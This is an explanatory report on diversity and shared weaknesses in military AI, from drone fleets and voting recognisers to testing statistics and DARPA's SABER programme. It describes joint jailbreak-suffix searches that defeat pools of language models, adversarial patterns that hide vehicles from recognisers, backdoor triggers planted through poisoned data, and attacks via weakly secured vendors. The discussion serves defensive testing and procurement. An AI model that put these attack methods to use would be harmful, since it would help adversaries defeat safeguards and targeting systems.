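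In July 2014, after a fire in one aircraft's engine, the Pentagon grounded all its F-35s. A second type of engine might have kept some of them flying. The 2007 estimate of its added cost, $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, was a little over 1 percent of the $338 billion that the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing, buying and maintaining the F-35. Whether that was worth paying depends on how likely a long grounding is and how much harm it would do in a war, which an estimate of price savings doesn't measure.

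The Navy once tried a cheaper arrangement for another engine, the F404, by hiring Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that the contractors became somewhat more responsive, but there was no competition between designs. A second factory could protect the Navy if the other closed, but a design flaw would have appeared in engines from both. Similarly, a ministry that has two vendors fine-tune the same public model has a second supplier, but both versions may share the original model's flaws.

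### Ukraine's "zoo" of drones

Ukraine's drone fleet is the opposite of the F-35, with many small products and few common parts. It includes so many types that people often call it a "zoo". Types that need different batteries, controllers and spare parts can't easily share supplies.

Diversity is expensive even if the total number of drones stays the same, because types with different parts need separate reserves of spares. As a rough example, suppose a unit uses an average of 16 replacement motors a month, and the number varies at random. To be reasonably sure of not running out, it should keep about 24, which is the average plus two standard deviations. If it flies four types with different motors, and each type uses an average of 4 a month, it should keep about 8 for each, or 32 in all. The reserve above average use doubles from 8 motors to 16, although total use stays the same.

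Training time also grows with the number of types. If an operator needs three days to learn a new type, training 20 operators on one type takes 60 operator-days, and training them all on four takes 240. The unit can have each operator specialise instead, but then a casualty may leave drones without a trained operator, and a late delivery may leave operators without drones they can fly. Repair workshops must also either learn every type or depend on a few specialists.

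Standard batteries, connectors and controls would reduce these costs without making the drones' AI more alike. The drones' software could still vary behind a common interface, as the F-35's engines were meant to. Common controls and connectors would carry some risk, because a flaw in the control software could affect every type that uses it.

Variety can make Russian countermeasures less effective, and the reason is clearest for radio links. A jammer has limited power, so if it has to cover three equally wide frequency bands at once, it can put only a third of its power into each, and drones can fly closer to the jammer before they lose contact. Because this benefit comes from the radios, it would be just as large if every drone carried the same recogniser, and a planner can't infer from it whether one paint pattern would fool them all.

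This mix of drones may vary much less in its AI than in its airframes, since several manufacturers buy NORDA Dynamics' targeting software. A unit could stock four kinds of motor and train on four sets of controls while relying on one model to recognise trucks. It would bear most of the cost of diversity but get little protection against an exploit of that model. To hedge against such exploits, a force would do better with few airframes and several recognition models.

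### More vendors to attack

Every additional vendor is also another company an enemy can break into. Each has employees with access to the model, servers that build and send out updates, and suppliers of its own. An enemy who wants to plant a hidden flaw in a drone's software can target the vendor with the weakest security.

Security updates make the problem continuous. Suppose a product has four serious flaws a year, and each stays open for a month before the force installs a fix. If the flaws don't overlap, the product is exposed for a third of the year. With three such products whose flaws appear independently, at least one is exposed about 70 percent of the time. If the staff who used to maintain one product have to maintain all three, each fix will probably take longer.

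How much an enemy gains from an unpatched flaw depends on how well the force has separated the products. In a mixed fleet with separate update servers and passwords, taking over one vendor's software may give him a third of the drones. If all the drones connect to one command network with few internal barriers, he may be able to use that third to reach the rest. On a voting drone, giving each model its own processor would make it harder for hostile code in one vendor's model to take over all three, but would add weight and use more power.

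To train three good recognisers, a ministry also has to give three companies its footage of enemy vehicles, which may reveal what its sensors can see and which vehicles it has never filmed. An enemy who steals a copy from any one company can use it to train surrogate models for attacking all three recognisers. The ministry could give each company a different part of the footage, so that a theft reveals less and the models share fewer gaps, but each model would then have fewer examples to learn from.

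## Can shared weaknesses be found before an enemy finds them?

Testers can find some shared weaknesses by attacking all the versions together, but no test can show that none remain. Different labels or code don't rule out shared weaknesses either, since programs written in different languages by different companies' agents have failed on exactly the same inputs. A buyer therefore has to measure how the versions fail, most simply by counting how often they fail together on ordinary inputs.

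### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose two versions fail together with probability p on each input. The chance of running n representative tests without a coincident failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can be 95 percent confident that p is below a chosen limit if this chance is only 5 percent at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Showing that the rate of coincident failures is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if none occur, and about 47,000 if one does. The tests also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so they count as far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

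In a 1991 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that systems such as aircraft controls need. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten this enough. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding just the last fault that mattered would take between 19 and 66 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use.

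Engineers could avoid all this testing if they could multiply the versions' failure rates together. Suppose three versions each process one input a second and fail on one in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that their majority vote fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the chance between zero and about 1 percent. The upper limit is closer to half a percent, because the vote fails only when at least two versions fail at once, but the range is still far too wide to be useful.

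Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute the assumption that versions fail independently where failures are common enough to count, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable systems. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. An engineer could test them for 100 years and probably never see two fail together. If he concluded that they fail independently, he would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

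Image recognisers are much less reliable than aircraft controls, so a buyer can often run the number of tests required. Showing that a vote fails on less than one picture in 100 takes only about 300 tests. But the result covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one truck in 100,000 has markings that defeat all the models. A random sample of 30,000 trucks has a 74 percent chance of including none of these. If the enemy discovers the markings and paints them on every truck, the vote will fail every time, even though the test result was correct for the trucks that the tester sampled.

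### Measuring which errors detectors share

Nagao and Machida propose two measures of how the errors of several object detectors overlap. Neither depends on the voting rule. For each picture, they list all the real objects and all the false detections, and record which detectors got each item wrong. Then they average over the pictures:

coverage = 1 − average of (errors made by every detector / all items)

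certainty = 1 − average of (errors made by at least one detector / all items)

Suppose a picture shows four trucks and two detectors make no false reports. Both find the first two trucks, only one finds the third, and neither finds the fourth. Coverage is 75 percent and certainty is 50 percent. Any voting rule will score between these figures, because it can't recover an object that every detector missed and won't discard one that every detector found.

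Pairs of detectors with different architectures generally had higher coverage in Nagao and Machida's driving simulator, but the lowest coverage among the 21 possible pairs of seven detectors, 84.2 percent, also came from two different architectures, SSD and YOLOv5n. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which both belong to the YOLO family, did slightly better at 85.5 percent. One likely reason is that coverage depends on accuracy as well as diversity. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors whose individual scores the paper reports, and a weak detector leaves more errors for the other to correct.

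Nagao and Machida also suggest choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones, but their own results include an exception. When the first two are FCOS and SSD, YOLOv5n has lower certainty with both than YOLOv11n does, yet adding it raises coverage to 93.7 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for YOLOv11n. A buyer would do better to measure each trio's coverage directly.

Nagao and Machida didn't test either measure under attack. A high score therefore shows that the detectors make different mistakes on ordinary pictures, which is useful for reliability but is little evidence of security. A tester could recalculate coverage on pictures altered to fool all the detectors at once. This would give the share of objects that at least one detector still got right, although a majority vote would need two.

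### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure diversity by how differently the models in a pool can be broken. They start with one input, such as a picture or a request, and a limit on how much an attacker may change it. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness is

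(smallest number of altered inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool) / M

If one altered input defeats all eight models in a pool, the score is 1/8, or 0.125, and if each model needs a different one, the score is 1. The score is also 1 when no set of inputs defeats enough of the models, so a score of 1 can mean either eight separate weaknesses or no weakness within the limit.

Needing a different input for each model hinders an enemy more against some systems than others. An enemy who plants instructions in documents can send as many variants as he likes, so needing three variants instead of one may barely slow him down. But to hide a truck from every drone in a mixed fleet, he needs a single pattern that works on all the models.

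Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is impractical for large models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it step by step. They search for one input that defeats every model, set aside the models it does defeat, and repeat the search on the rest until the inputs have defeated the chosen share of models.

The first test used three pools of 20 models that recognise handwritten digits. Models in the first pool differed only in their random starting values, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The attacker needed the most separate attacks against the third pool, particularly when limited to small changes. That pool's models were also slightly more accurate, at 99.2 percent compared with about 98 percent, which might account for part of the difference.

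They then trained these 20 varied models on 240,000 pictures labelled by the same larger model, a technique called distillation. Distillation noticeably reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85 percent of the pool, but attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the change.

In the main experiments, one pool had six language models, five from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Another had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the original models with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and with versions trained further on reasoning attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. The paper lists the Claude version as 4.6 in some places and 4.5 in others.

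The attack added a string of up to 30 tokens (word fragments) to a harmful request. One program generated the start of the string, and a search extended it one token at a time, keeping the strings that made all the remaining models most likely to begin a cooperative answer. A model counted as defeated if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. The table shows the average number of strings needed per request. If the search never defeated enough models, the request counted as needing one string per model.

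| Models to defeat | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 of 6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 of 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All 8 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 of 8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

After both rounds of training, a single string was usually enough to defeat four of the six models, and four would decide a vote among them. The eight models from several developers held up better, but even before any shared training, two strings were enough on average to defeat half of them.

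In a pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reduced systemic robustness by 15.0 percent and individual robustness by only 5.3 percent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trends with other attack methods, including one that rewrites the whole request in ordinary language.

These results are a reason to ask vendors whether their models learned from the same teacher, but they don't isolate the teacher's effect. The experiments compare each pool with its own earlier state, and further training might weaken safeguards whatever its source. A better comparison would be a pool whose models had the same amount of extra training from different teachers. The six original models were also base models without safety training, so their harmful answers are weak evidence of how well safeguards hold.

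The estimates can also be too high, because the search may miss better attacks. For a pool of eight models, the procedure could use up to about three times as many inputs as necessary, even if every step finds the input that defeats the most models. A low score is therefore good evidence that models share weaknesses, but a high score may only mean that the search was poor.

### What a useful test would do

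A test for shared weaknesses should attack all the versions jointly. Even models that were rarely fooled by attacks designed for one another have failed together almost every time under an adaptive attack on all of them. The testers should have copies of the models and know the voting rule, since an enemy who captures a drone running the system may have both. They should search separately for patterns that hide a target and patterns that provoke a wrong strike. They should then print or paint the most effective patterns and test them on real objects, because a pattern that works on a digital image may fail on a truck.

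Testers should measure how often attacks transfer in each direction, because a single average would hide differences like the one between GPT-5 and the weaker models in the website test. If attacks on model A defeat B but attacks on B rarely defeat A, protecting A's code and weights matters more than protecting B's. They should also compare each rate with the rate expected if the models failed independently.

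Each update makes part of the evidence outdated. Testers can start by replaying the old attacks, which takes little effort, but they also need to search for new ones because the vendor may have trained the model on the old ones. Keeping some attacks secret from vendors helps testers tell whether a model has improved generally or has only learned to resist the attacks it was trained on.

Some shared flaws are almost impossible to find by attacking finished models. A backdoor attack, for example, poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it encounters a particular trigger. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, describes testing every possible trigger as intractable. A buyer therefore has to trace each model's origins: its training pictures, the company that labelled them, any public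 model it started from, any model whose outputs it was trained on, and the software that runs it. If two vendors used the same source, testers can check that source first.

Testers can check their methods by planting a flaw. The National Academies suggest simulating a backdoor attack to see whether a monitoring system notices it. A ministry could train two models on the same tampered data and give them to a red team, a group that plays the enemy, without revealing the trigger. If the team misses the planted weakness, its failure to find one in the real models is weak evidence that none exists.

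### What military testers have done

The National Academies found that existing research relies on benchmark datasets that don't adequately simulate attacks in operation. They also found that defences prepared for known attacks don't work against novel ones, that making a model more resistant often makes it less accurate, and that the effect of attacks on people working with AI is poorly understood. They recommended that the Air Force fund research on the trade-off between resistance and performance under operational conditions.

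The study considers attacks that need unrestricted access to a model unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's deployed systems, given their usual protections. But the same chapter says an enemy could develop such an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to a deployed one. Small drones that the enemy can recover also have less protection than a server on an air base. The study suggests considering "battle reserve" models, which would presumably stay out of use until a war so that an enemy couldn't practise on them.

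DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which has ended, developed defences against deceptive inputs and tools for testing those defences. Its current programme, SABER, is meant to test complete systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of battlefield AI as still largely unknown.

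Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, put it more bluntly in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*: "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". He planned two nine-month exercises in which a red team would combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. In one, the team would try to slow down a ground vehicle that may carry cameras, thermal sensors, lidar and radar. In the other, it would try to make the missions of a drone with a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor fail.

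SABER scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 10. P is then 0.5 and R is 2. An attack with the same T and C that slowed the vehicle to 5 km/h would raise R to 2.4, which is the 20 percent improvement the programme requires by the third experiment.

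This score could help a buyer judge diversity because it includes the enemy's effort. Testers could attack a drone that runs one model, then the same drone running three models and a voter. If the three models barely increased the time and cost of an equally damaging attack, they would add little security. DARPA's public plans for SABER don't call for this comparison, though Bastian expects methods developed on the two test systems to work on other battlefield systems.

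In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argued that testing had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and development process around it. This matters for diversity because separate models often share those parts. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits SABER to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things, so it won't test the language models that the Pentagon now buys from several vendors.

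The programme is at a fairly early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts its value at $3.9 million. If the 24-month schedule began with that award, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 until early 2027, followed by the drone exercise. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

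The military may never publish its most useful test results. Bastian's plan separates public work from controlled and classified work, and the National Academies advise classifying some research because the enemy's AI may have similar weaknesses. The public therefore can't tell whether the military has tested several of its models jointly, which attacks worked, or how many components the models share. Secrecy is reasonable because a list of inputs that defeat every model in a force would be extremely valuable to an enemy. But vendors need some of that information to fix their models.
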